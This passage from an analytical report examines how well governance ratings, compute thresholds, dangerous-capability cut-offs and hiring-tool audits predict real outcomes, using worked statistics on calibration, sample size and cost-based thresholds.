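| Company characteristics | 98 | 11 | 11% | 10% |
| With GMI's rating | 240 | 28 | 12% | 26% |

The second model found 17 more restatements but raised 125 more false alarms. The share of companies classified correctly fell from 88% to 80%, while flagging none would have been correct 93% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure for rare failures, because a metric can score well without detecting any. It would be fairer to compare the models with both flagging the same number of companies. The share of flags that are correct usually falls as a model flags more, so the second model was probably a small improvement because its share stayed at about 12%.

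Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers fitted and tested each model on the same companies.

*Rating the ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010) is the journal version of the working paper that supplies the effect sizes above, and it reached much the same conclusion. The working paper said the ratings' predictive validity was "well below the threshold" needed to support the raters' bold claims. The journal version limited this criticism to the claims of "most of these firms". It also examined companies' cost of debt, according to Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* (2010).

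### The raters' replies

ISS told Bandler and Burke that its rating was "a tool, not a talisman", and a manager at its parent company, RiskMetrics, said it "was not designed to be a predictive tool". Supporters of pandemic preparedness indices used the same defence. ISS's defence is less convincing because the company had advertised what its ratings could have done about Enron.

GMI's chief executive, Howard Sherman, objected in Governance Intelligence's *Much ado about nothing* (2008) that the study covered too short a period and only about a third of the companies GMI rated. He also said that good governance should show up in a lower cost of capital. The missing companies matter only if GMI's ratings worked better for them. His point about the cost of capital was fair, and the later addition of debt costs partly addressed it.

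The Corporate Library replied in The D&O Diary's *Governance ratings how good are they* (2008) that the four firms were measuring different things. It looked for weak boards that investors should avoid. It also said the study had found a significant link between its ratings and both restatements and operating performance. In the working paper, though, the link with restatements came from the firm's accounting sub-score, not its main rating. Audit Integrity's chief executive praised the study.

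The raters also pointed out that investors kept buying their ratings. But Daines and colleagues suggested that investors might have wanted the underlying data, or protection if a client later accused them of carelessness. They invited any rater that objected to their model to publish the right one, along with its record of predictions.

Later studies found more support for some of the ratings. In *Does Corporate Governance Matter?*, Plazzi and Torous (2016) found that changes in a company's Audit Integrity score predicted its return on assets. Buying highly rated shares and betting against poorly rated ones earned about 5% a year after adjusting for risk, mostly because of the poorly rated ones. This fits the pattern in the earlier study. Guest and Nerino (2019) found that share prices fell by 1.14% over the three days around an ISS downgrade. They interpret this as a sign that the ratings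 contain independent information, but prices could also fall because investors trust ISS, whether or not its ratings are right.

By then, the ISS score they had argued about was gone. RiskMetrics stopped updating it in March 2010 and planned to discontinue it that June, according to FW Cook's *RiskMetrics Group Releases Governance Risk Indicators (GRId) Tool to Measure Governance-Related Risk* (2010). The tool that replaced it rated companies in four categories and had no overall score.

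### A harder test against a baseline

A baseline is a simple prediction that a metric has to beat. The D&O Diary, whose author used to run a business insuring directors against lawsuits, reports that a company's size, industry and age predicted lawsuits much better than its governance did. If so, an insurer gains little from a governance score that mostly follows size.

Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2023), in *How important is corporate governance?*, tested whether over a hundred governance features from 2001 to 2016 could predict outcomes such as restatements. Their machine learning models could pick up complicated combinations of features, such as a rule that applies only to companies with long-serving boards. For restatements, they trained each model only on earlier years, using data up to 2012 to predict 2013, data up to 2013 to predict 2014, and so on.

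Forecasts based on ordinary company characteristics were generally more accurate than a forecast based on the average outcome, but for nearly all outcomes, adding governance features did not significantly improve them. For return on assets, the typical error in the validation years was 0.086 using company characteristics, with or without governance features, and 0.138 using governance features alone.

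The main exception was credit ratings, which governance features did help to predict. Standard & Poor's considers governance when it sets those ratings, so the result may only reflect part of its method. An AI metric could seem more predictive than it is for the same reason if it were tested against another organisation's safety rating.

Gow and Larcker worked on both studies, so the second isn't fully independent of the first. Governance might also affect outcomes through the characteristics in the baseline, which would hide its contribution. But if the baseline were only capturing the effect of governance, governance alone should have predicted about as well as the baseline, and it usually did worse.

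### Designing a forward test for an AI metric

The regulator in the earlier example has used its metric for software that screens job applications to score 400 employers. It has decided that an employer fails if trained recruiters find, within two years, that the employer's software wrongly rejects more than a tenth of qualified applicants.

The regulator first deposits a dated copy of the scores, the evidence behind them, the formula and the analysis code. If it later improves the formula, the new version needs its own test, because a new formula can change a company's score even when the company hasn't changed. Takeover defences rarely change, and The Corporate Library's sub-score for them had a correlation of 0.94 between 2005 and 2006. The correlation for ISS's equivalent was 0.25, quite possibly because ISS had changed its model. A client comparing ISS's scores for the two years couldn't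 tell whether a difference came from the company or only from the formula.

The study should also withhold the scores from employers and inspectors until the two years are over, so that nobody acts on them. It also needs a rule for how to count employers that go bankrupt or stop using the software. If low scorers are more likely to abandon bad software, dropping those that do from the results would make the metric look worse than it is.

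Finally, the regulator builds a baseline from the number of applications, the sector and past complaints. It fits two models on earlier employers, one with the baseline alone and one with the governance score added, and freezes both. Fitting the second model also turns the score into a probability. The regulator needs that probability to check the score's predictions, because a governance score of 34% doesn't mean a 34% chance of anything.

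### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model separates failures from non-failures. The usual measure is the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Calibration is whether the predicted probabilities are right. Of the employers with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should fail. Suppose the model with the governance score gives these results:

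| Employers | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with the lowest risk | 4 | 2 |
| Next 100 | 8 | 4 |
| Next 100 | 16 | 8 |
| 100 with the highest risk | 32 | 16 |

The model ranks employers reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.71 (counting a pair of employers in the same risk group as half a success). Its calibration is poor, because it predicts twice as many failures as there were. If the regulator inspects every employer with a predicted risk above 20%, it will visit the whole highest-risk group, where the true failure rate is 16%. Halving every prediction would fix this without changing the AUC, which depends only on the order of the predictions.

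The third figure to report is the gain over the baseline. If the baseline alone has an AUC of 0.68, the governance score adds 0.03. With only 30 failures, the 95% interval for that gain runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.10 (assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the two AUC estimates). The regulator would need about 150 failures, or 2,000 employers at the same failure rate, for the interval around a gain of 0.03 to exclude zero.

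Sellers of cybersecurity ratings often report a simpler comparison of breach rates between low-rated and high-rated companies. Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026) cite two examples in *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*. BitSight says companies near the bottom of its scale are five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those near the top, and SecurityScorecard gives a ratio of 13.8 between its F and A grades.

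These ratios compare only A-rated companies with F-rated ones. If 0.5% of A-rated companies had a breach in a year, a ratio of 13.8 would mean that 6.9% of F-rated companies did and the other 93% didn't. The ratios also don't show how much the rating improves on predictions based on company size alone. Large companies have more systems to attack, and journalists are more likely to notice their breaches.

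### What nine or twelve companies can show

Ratings of AI developers cover very few companies. The natural test is a rank correlation, which compares each company's place in the ranking with its place on the outcome. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of companies. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To be significant at the 5% level, it has to reach these values:

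| Companies | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 4 | None |
| 9 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 0.59 |

The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies and SaferAI scored twelve. With so few companies, one surprise can pull an otherwise perfect prediction well below statistical significance. Suppose the company ranked first of nine later has the worst safety record, while the other eight finish in the predicted order. The top company is eight places out and the others are one place out each, so the squared differences add up to 64 + 8 = 72, and the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 432/720 = 0.40.

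A test on twelve companies would usually miss a real but modest link between scores and later outcomes. If the true correlation is 0.3, the test has about a 15% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance requires about 85 companies, far more than either rating covers. A null result with twelve companies is therefore very weak evidence that no link exists. A promising result is also weak evidence, because an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.83.

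Repeating the test every year adds less evidence than it seems to. ISS's scores had a correlation of 0.85 from one year to the next, so a second year mostly tested the same ranking again. Counting deployments instead of companies adds a bit more, but deployments from one company tend to share its strengths and weaknesses. If outcomes within a company have a correlation of 0.2, 600 deployments, 50 from each of twelve companies, provide about as much evidence as 56 independent ones. And if the score is for the whole company, there are still only twelve scores to test.

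Scoring each deployment separately and testing metrics that cover more cases would both be better. With the 135 countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI, a correlation of about 0.17 would be statistically significant. It would be harder to show that the index adds any predictive power beyond that of national income.

### Predictive evidence for AI scores

*EmbodiedGovBench* hasn't yet linked its scores to behaviour after deployment. It tested four robot-control systems in 125 simulated scenarios. A system with a built-in governance filter scored 0.94 out of 1, while the other three scored between 0.58 and 0.72. The ranking stayed the same under three sets of weights.

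The developers took the correct answers from their own policy tables, which they recommend that independent experts check. The filter does the sort of thing the tables reward, such as blocking forbidden actions and logging decisions, so its high score shows that the benchmark can detect such a filter, but not that robots with one cause fewer accidents.

Following these four systems after deployment wouldn't settle the question either. Even if scores were unrelated to accidents, there would be a 1 in 24 chance that ranking the systems from fewest accidents to most would match their ranking from best score to worst. The 125 scenarios make each system's score more precise, but the follow-up would still compare only four systems.

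*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes predicting AI failures from patterns across many cases, without first understanding the mechanism, as epidemiologists did when they linked smoking to lung cancer. Each exchange between a professional and an AI system becomes a record with eight fields. A second AI model scores whether the advice follows the relevant policy and whether evidence supports it. In a small trial, that model gave the same scores on two runs. Tempest-Walters leaves studying the link between these scores and real outcomes to the third stage of a future research programme.

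The most detailed part of the plan tests only whether the short record predicts the alignment scores nearly as well as the full conversation does, with an AUC no more than 0.05 lower. Passing would show that the short record keeps the useful information. But because another AI model assigns the scores, passing wouldn't show that patients or borrowers are harmed more when scores are low.

The plan does have a good safeguard. Researchers can revise the fields using 80% of the records, while the other 20% stay frozen for one final test. Tempest-Walters estimates that each area of work, such as medicine or lending, needs about 500 records for an 80% chance of passing if the summary loses nothing. If an area had only 500 in total, the frozen set would have 100 records and a roughly 30% chance of passing. Tempest-Walters says the frozen set needs its own power calculation, which would probably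 call for around 2,500 records in each area.

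## Turning a score into a threshold

A forward test can show how likely a deployment is to fail, but a regulator still has to decide what probability of failure is too high. That decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Setting a cut-off from costs

Suppose the regulator can either suspend a deployment or leave it alone. Call the probability of failure p, the cost of a false alarm F and the cost of a miss M. Suspending has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the suspension is a mistake only if the deployment would have been fine. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × M. Suspension is the cheaper choice when

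pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is a 1/21 risk of failure, or about 4.8%. Of 21 deployments at exactly this level of risk, one would fail on average, and that failure would do as much harm as needlessly suspending the other 20. Suspending a deployment can therefore be justified even when it has a 95% chance of being harmless.

Regulators can therefore be right to act on flags that are mostly wrong. In the earlier example with a 1% base rate, only 90 of the 1,080 flags (8%) were correct, but that is above the 4.8% threshold. Acting on them prevents 90 misses, which would do as much harm as 1,800 false alarms, and causes only 990 false alarms. If a miss were less than 11 times as harmful as a false alarm, acting on these flags would do more harm than good.

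The rule assumes that suspension prevents the whole loss. If an action prevents only a share e of it, the cut-off rises to F / (F + eM). If M is still 20 times F, the cut-off for an order that halves the harm is 1/11, or 9.1%. Actions with a smaller F have lower cut-offs, so one score may need several cut-offs. If F for a document request is a thousandth of M, and the request leads to changes that halve the harm, the cut-off is about 0.2%.

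People will disagree about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, partly because a false alarm harms the developer and a miss harms the public. They can narrow the disagreement by agreeing on a range. If everyone accepts that a miss is between 10 and 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off lies between 2.0% and 9.1%, and they need to argue only about deployments in that range.

The probabilities also have to be right. In the earlier example of 400 employers, the model predicted twice as many failures as there were. With a 4.8% cut-off, inspectors would visit the three riskiest groups, whose predicted failure rates were 8%, 16% and 32%. But the actual rate in the 8% group was 4%, which is below the cut-off, so leaving that group alone would cost less. Inspecting all 100 of its employers would cause 96 false alarms to prevent four failures, and four failures cost only as much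 as 80 false alarms.

The rule also works backwards, to show what a proposed cut-off implies. Acting only above 20% implies that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. Sahoo and Chhawacharia's threshold of 0.6, read as a probability, would imply that a false alarm is 1.5 times as bad as a miss, which is an odd judgement for a score meant to protect democracy. They probably don't mean this, since their score isn't a probability, but that leaves 0.6 with no known relationship to how bad each kind of mistake is.

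### The European Union's 10²⁵ threshold

The EU's AI Act has a much simpler threshold. Under *Article 51* (European Commission), a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that computer chips perform. Such capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, but can contest the presumption.

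Compute therefore stands in for capability, which stands in for risk. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, sets the demanding standard that thresholds should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk".

The evidence linking compute to capability is better than the evidence linking capability to systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites an analysis of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute were better at predicting text. Compute also correlates weakly with average performance across many tasks, but it doesn't reliably predict performance on any one of them. The study describes the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk as "poorly understood". On this evidence, the threshold meets only part of the recital's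 standard.

Neither Article 51 nor recital 111 derives the 10²⁵ threshold from costs or probabilities. Erben and colleagues infer that lawmakers "likely" chose it to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. That would be a reasonable way to identify those models, but it doesn't show that models become dangerous enough at 10²⁵ to justify the extra duties.

### Measuring the compute

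Developers have to estimate compute, and there are two ways to do it. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of top speed the chips achieve. Utilisation is typically between 20% and 60%. Suppose a developer runs 5,000 chips for 50 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The total is 0.86 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation, which is below the threshold, and 1.08 × 10²⁵ at 50%, which is above it.

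The parameter method uses the model's design:

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the small pieces of text a model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the text and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

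For 23 models with enough public information, the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both estimates and regulators use the geometric mean. With estimates of 0.80 × 10²⁵ and 1.12 × 10²⁵, the mean would be 0.95 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. An error of this size matters only near the threshold, since models differ in compute by many powers of ten.

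Deciding which compute to count can affect the total far more. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to generate each move and only 10¹¹ to train on it. Leaving out the self-play would shrink its total more than 500-fold. Erben and colleagues would count the self-play, because the moves were useful mainly for training that particular model. They would leave out compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse, but they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Two honest developers could therefore report quite different totals for similar models.

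### How many models exceed it, and whether it has changed

Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed the threshold at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across their intervals, the lowest bound was 25 models and the highest was 2,007.

Public counts also vary. *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a compliance news item from Tech Jacks Solutions, cites the research group Epoch AI for a count of more than 30 models in May 2026. In April, Tech Jacks Solutions had reported 12 "notable" models, also from Epoch AI. Such a large jump in a month suggests that the counts used different definitions, so "probably a few dozen" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

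The number of models above the threshold matters because the Commission has few people to examine them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is three people per model if the threshold captures 12 models, and about one if it captures 30. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

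Whether to raise a compute threshold over time depends on its purpose. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the largest training runs quadruple every year, a threshold that keeps pace with them must rise 64-fold in three years. But developers also learn to get the same capability from less compute. If the amount needed halves every year, a threshold that tracks a fixed level of capability must fall to an eighth of its original value over the same period. Two thresholds that started equal would then differ by a factor of 512.

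The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which favours a higher threshold. The cost rule doesn't depend on how a model compares with others, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. Erben and colleagues point out that it may become less dangerous as defences improve, but that needs evidence, and a good safety record so far wouldn't be enough. If 30 models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP caused no serious harm, the true failure rate could still be almost 10% (the one-sided 95% upper limit), about twice the 4.8% cut-off.

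The threshold appears to be unchanged as of December 2026. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April, experts and governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The EU amended the Act in May and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. But the text in Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, which the company checked against the official consolidated version, still gives the threshold as 10²⁵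 and has not changed since the EU adopted it. *Beyond Training* also listed the threshold as in force in September.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, is a leading defender of compute thresholds. The study draws on a 2024 paper by Heim and Leonie Koessler and gives four main reasons to use them: compute correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and thresholds based on it burden only well-funded developers.

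The second reason is the strongest. Nobody can test the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, but Erben and colleagues think a developer usually knows one to three weeks before the main training run that it will cross the threshold. Regulators could use that time to prepare.

AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that compute thresholds are shortsighted. As *Beyond Training* summarizes the argument, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and much of a model's capability depends on how people use it. A model can also improve its answers after training by using more compute to reason for longer or try many times. In an example from *Beyond Training*, one design needs 10²⁶ training operations to reach a capability that another reaches with 10²⁴ by doing more work when answering. The EU threshold lies between these two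 figures, a factor of ten from each.

Some results in the Joint Research Centre study support Hooker. One small model's score on a set of school maths problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original training compute. Erben and colleagues reply that small models still seem less flexible than large ones across subjects, and that these low-compute techniques work best on a model that has already had a lot of training.

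Hooker's objections are most damaging if a regulator treats every model below the threshold as safe. They matter less if the regulator uses compute to choose which models to examine first, because an unnecessary examination does much less harm than an unnecessary ban. *Beyond Training* also cites researchers who accept thresholds provided that regulators add capability tests and monitoring after release.

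How regulators combine these measures matters too. Take 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and two independent indicators, compute and a capability test, each with 80% sensitivity and specificity. The last two columns give the total cost of mistakes, counting a false alarm as 1:

| Rule for flagging a model | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss is 20 | Cost if a miss is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
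| High compute | 2.0 | 18.0 | 58 | 22 |
| High compute and a failed test | 3.6 | 3.6 | 76 | 11 |
| High compute or a failed test | 0.4 | 32.4 | 40 | 33 |

Requiring both is best when a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and worst when it is 20 times as bad. A regulator that tests only models above the compute threshold is in effect requiring both, because it will never test a dangerous model below it.

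The AI Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission classify a model below 10²⁵ as a systemic risk by its own decision. Article 52, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A model that crosses 10²⁵ falls under the presumption without a decision, so a claim that the Commission has "designated" a model is worth checking against the decision itself.

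A third possible indicator is reach, the number of people who interact directly with a model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) proposes it as a complement to compute and capability. A biased model with hundreds of millions of users could do widespread harm even if its capabilities were ordinary, and a compute threshold could easily miss it.

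### A cut-off at the knee of a curve

Some designers plot the benefits of a looser cut-off against its risks and choose the "knee", the point where the curve bends most sharply. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) does this for automated content moderation on Reddit, using historical decisions and no live enforcement.

An AI auditor checked whether a community's rules could support each moderation decision. The defensibility score is the share of decisions that the rules could support, and the ambiguity score is the share for which they could also support the opposite decision. A community qualifies for automated moderation if its defensibility is high enough and its ambiguity low enough. O'Herlihy and Català compared four settings on 270 communities:

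| Setting | Minimum defensibility | Maximum ambiguity | Communities that qualify | Indefensible decisions among those automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 20% | 84.7% | 3.08% |
| Moderate | 85% | 15% | 77.4% | 2.76% |
| Standard | 90% | 15% | 77.4% | 2.76% |
| Strict | 95% | 10% | 62.7% | 2.36% |

Standard was chosen as the knee, but Moderate gives identical results. Every community that met the 15% ambiguity limit and had at least 85% defensibility also had at least 90%, so the data provide no reason to prefer 90% to 85%. The choice would matter for a new community that scored 87% with little ambiguity, and the test provides no basis for deciding how to treat it.

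Two settings tie, so the curve has only three distinct points, which is very few for locating a bend. Rescaling either axis can also make the bend look sharper or flatter.

The cost rule can show when each threshold is best, assuming that every community makes the same number of decisions and that human moderators would correct the indefensible ones. For every 100 decisions, moving from Lenient to Standard sends 7.3 more to humans and prevents 0.47 indefensible ones, or 6.5% of those sent. Moving from Standard to Strict sends another 14.7 and prevents another 0.66, or 4.5%. Standard is therefore the best of the three if an indefensible decision is between about 14 and 21 times as bad as an unnecessary human review. If it is 30 times as bad, Strict is better.

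That may be a sensible judgement for Reddit, where a mistake often means a deleted post. But someone who copied the method to automate loan decisions would adopt its cost ratio without choosing it. O'Herlihy and Català also overstate the benefit. They report that the gate cut the rate of indefensible decisions from 5.66% to 2.72% and call this a 64.9% reduction in risk, but the rate fell by only 52%.

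### A common threshold for dangerous capabilities

AI companies also set their own thresholds for capabilities that require stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these differed for cyberattacks. OpenAI's depended on what a model could do, Google DeepMind's on how much extra harm it might cause, and Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

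They propose a common minimum based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if it could complete the whole attack at least some of the time, using no more than 100 million tokens per attempt. Two models released in April 2026 illustrate the proposal:

| | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks completed | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
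| Average steps completed | 22 | 22 |
| Formal cyber threshold | None | Crossed |
| Proposed common threshold | Crossed | Crossed |

Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI responded by adding safeguards and limiting some access to trusted users, while Anthropic's policy didn't trigger any action, even though its model did at least as well on the test. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, since a company can restrict a model without a formal threshold, but outsiders had no published commitment to check its response against.

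Anterola and colleagues chose "more than zero" as the threshold because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, and because a specific success rate, such as 5%, would be harder to defend. To avoid relying on a single lucky attempt, they require the lower limit of an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval to be above zero. But a single success always meets this requirement, even if every other attempt fails. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a lower limit of about 0.25%.

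The number of attempts then becomes a hidden part of the threshold. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues want the number fixed in advance, but a common threshold also requires every company to use the same number. Requiring the lower limit of the estimated success rate to exceed 5% would guard against luck, but a model would then need at least three successes in ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 would no longer qualify.

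A model that fails every attempt hasn't been shown to be safe either. Anterola and colleagues list models with no successes in 10 or 15 attempts as having a success rate below 5%, but the 95% confidence intervals extend to 31% and 22%, respectively. The token budget also matters, because models got further with more tokens, with no sign of levelling off at 100 million.

Anterola and colleagues connect capability with harm by multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage each one does. They estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm. California and New York use $1 billion in damage as one criterion for a catastrophic risk. Staying below that would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

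This estimate is meant to supply the cost of a miss, which the EU threshold lacks. But it depends on the researchers' guesses about attack rates and safeguards, and it leaves out the use of AI for defence. The total also scales with the estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage, which ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Even the lowest figure would put the extra harm at about $14 billion a year, although comparing an annual total with a legal definition based on one incident is only a rough guide. For biological weapons, the researchers conclude that the evidence is too thin to set a number.

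They also argue that the common threshold doesn't depend on the dollar estimates, because the first completed attacks mark a real change in capability. Such a change is a good reason to look more closely at a model, but it doesn't show that the model's expected harm exceeds the harm of restricting it. A regulator could use compute to prepare for a test before the model exists, then use the test to decide whether to investigate. Before restricting access, the regulator would also need to estimate how much harm the restriction would prevent and how much it would burden legitimate users, including people who use the same model to find and fix security flaws.

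## Checking a threshold after it takes effect

A well-validated threshold can stop working within a few years because the evidence for it dates from a time when nobody had much reason to care about the score.

Companies may change their behaviour to suit the measure. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that people who know how they will be assessed start aiming at the measure instead of what it stands for. The psychologist Donald Campbell added in 1979 that a measure becomes less reliable as more decisions depend on it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over.

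The technology may also change, even if no one tries to game the threshold. The EU's compute threshold, for example, becomes outdated as developers learn to get more capability from the same compute. Coverage or reporting may change too. If a new law makes companies report incidents, the number of recorded incidents could double without any increase in harm.

These changes can be hard to tell apart. Take a metric with 90% sensitivity and specificity and 10,000 deployments, of which 1,000 would fail. Suppose the threshold becomes binding and the developers of half the failing deployments respond:

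| Response | Flags | Unflagged failures in scope | Failures out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 100 | 0 |
| They fix the deployments | 1,400 | 50 | 0 |
| They learn to pass without fixing anything | 1,350 | 550 | 0 |
| They arrange things so that the rule no longer applies | 1,350 | 50 | 500 |

Flags fall by about a quarter whichever way developers respond, so a regulator who only counts flags could mistake evasion for success. Checking 300 random unflagged deployments would find about 19 failures if developers had learned to pass without fixing the problem, but only about two if they had either fixed it or left the rule's scope. The regulator can tell those last two apart only by also counting the deployments that the rule doesn't cover.

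### Local Law 144 and the tools nobody can count

New York City's Local Law 144 makes that count very difficult. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its rules, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, took effect on July 5, 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for differences by sex and race. Employers must also publish a summary and notify applicants.

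The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, exactly at the limit of the four-fifths rule. Under this rule of thumb, US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

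Local Law 144 makes employers publish a ratio but doesn't require it to be 0.8 or any other value. Somebody could use the published ratio against them in a discrimination case, which gives employers a good reason to avoid being covered by the law.

The definition of a covered tool makes this fairly easy. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each, the law applies. If it gives the same software's score, the interview and the test equal weight, and never lets the score overrule the other two, the law doesn't apply.

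*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because some may not use the tools it covers and others may have decided that theirs aren't covered. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Stopping is lawful and may protect applicants, but it also removes those jobs from the data.

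Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But Wright and colleagues report that some of the 16 experts and practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024) thought many tools, perhaps most, would violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

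Selective publication could easily produce this gap. Suppose half of all tools have a low ratio, and employers publish 1% of the audits that find a low ratio and 40% of the rest. Only one published audit in 41 would then show a low ratio.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. Most of the difference from the earlier figure may come from counting audits instead of individual ratios. The earlier study's 13 distinct reports had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of the reports would contain at least one such ratio.

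### Choices inside the audit

An employer that does publish an audit still has choices that affect the result. The law leaves auditors to decide much of what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Suppose a tool's true ratio is 0.75, from selection rates of 50% and 37.5%. An audit with 100 applicants in each group has about a 35% chance of finding a ratio of 0.8 or more. If the employer can choose the best of three separate periods, the chance is more than 70%.

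Missing data can matter even more. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If 20 applicants of unknown sex in the earlier example were all women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would fall to 40/120 and their ratio to 0.67. If the tool had selected all 20, the ratio would be 1. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers consider it unlikely that all the applicants of unknown race or sex belong to one group. Under a milder assumption, the figure was 28%.

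Some audits used artificial data, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to give every group the same result, however biased the real tool is.

The statistic can also miss bias. For tools that score applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 and all of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0. Filippi and colleagues had a commercial interest in the rules because they worked for Holistic AI, which sells these audits, but their arithmetic is right.

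Official enforcement caught few of these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The city also relied on complaints, but 75% of test calls to its hotline about these tools never reached the right department. A low number of complaints was therefore very weak evidence of compliance. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

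Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to monitor. A regulator can avoid much of this problem by requiring every employer to declare which tools it uses, including those it considers exempt.

### Pressure on the scorers

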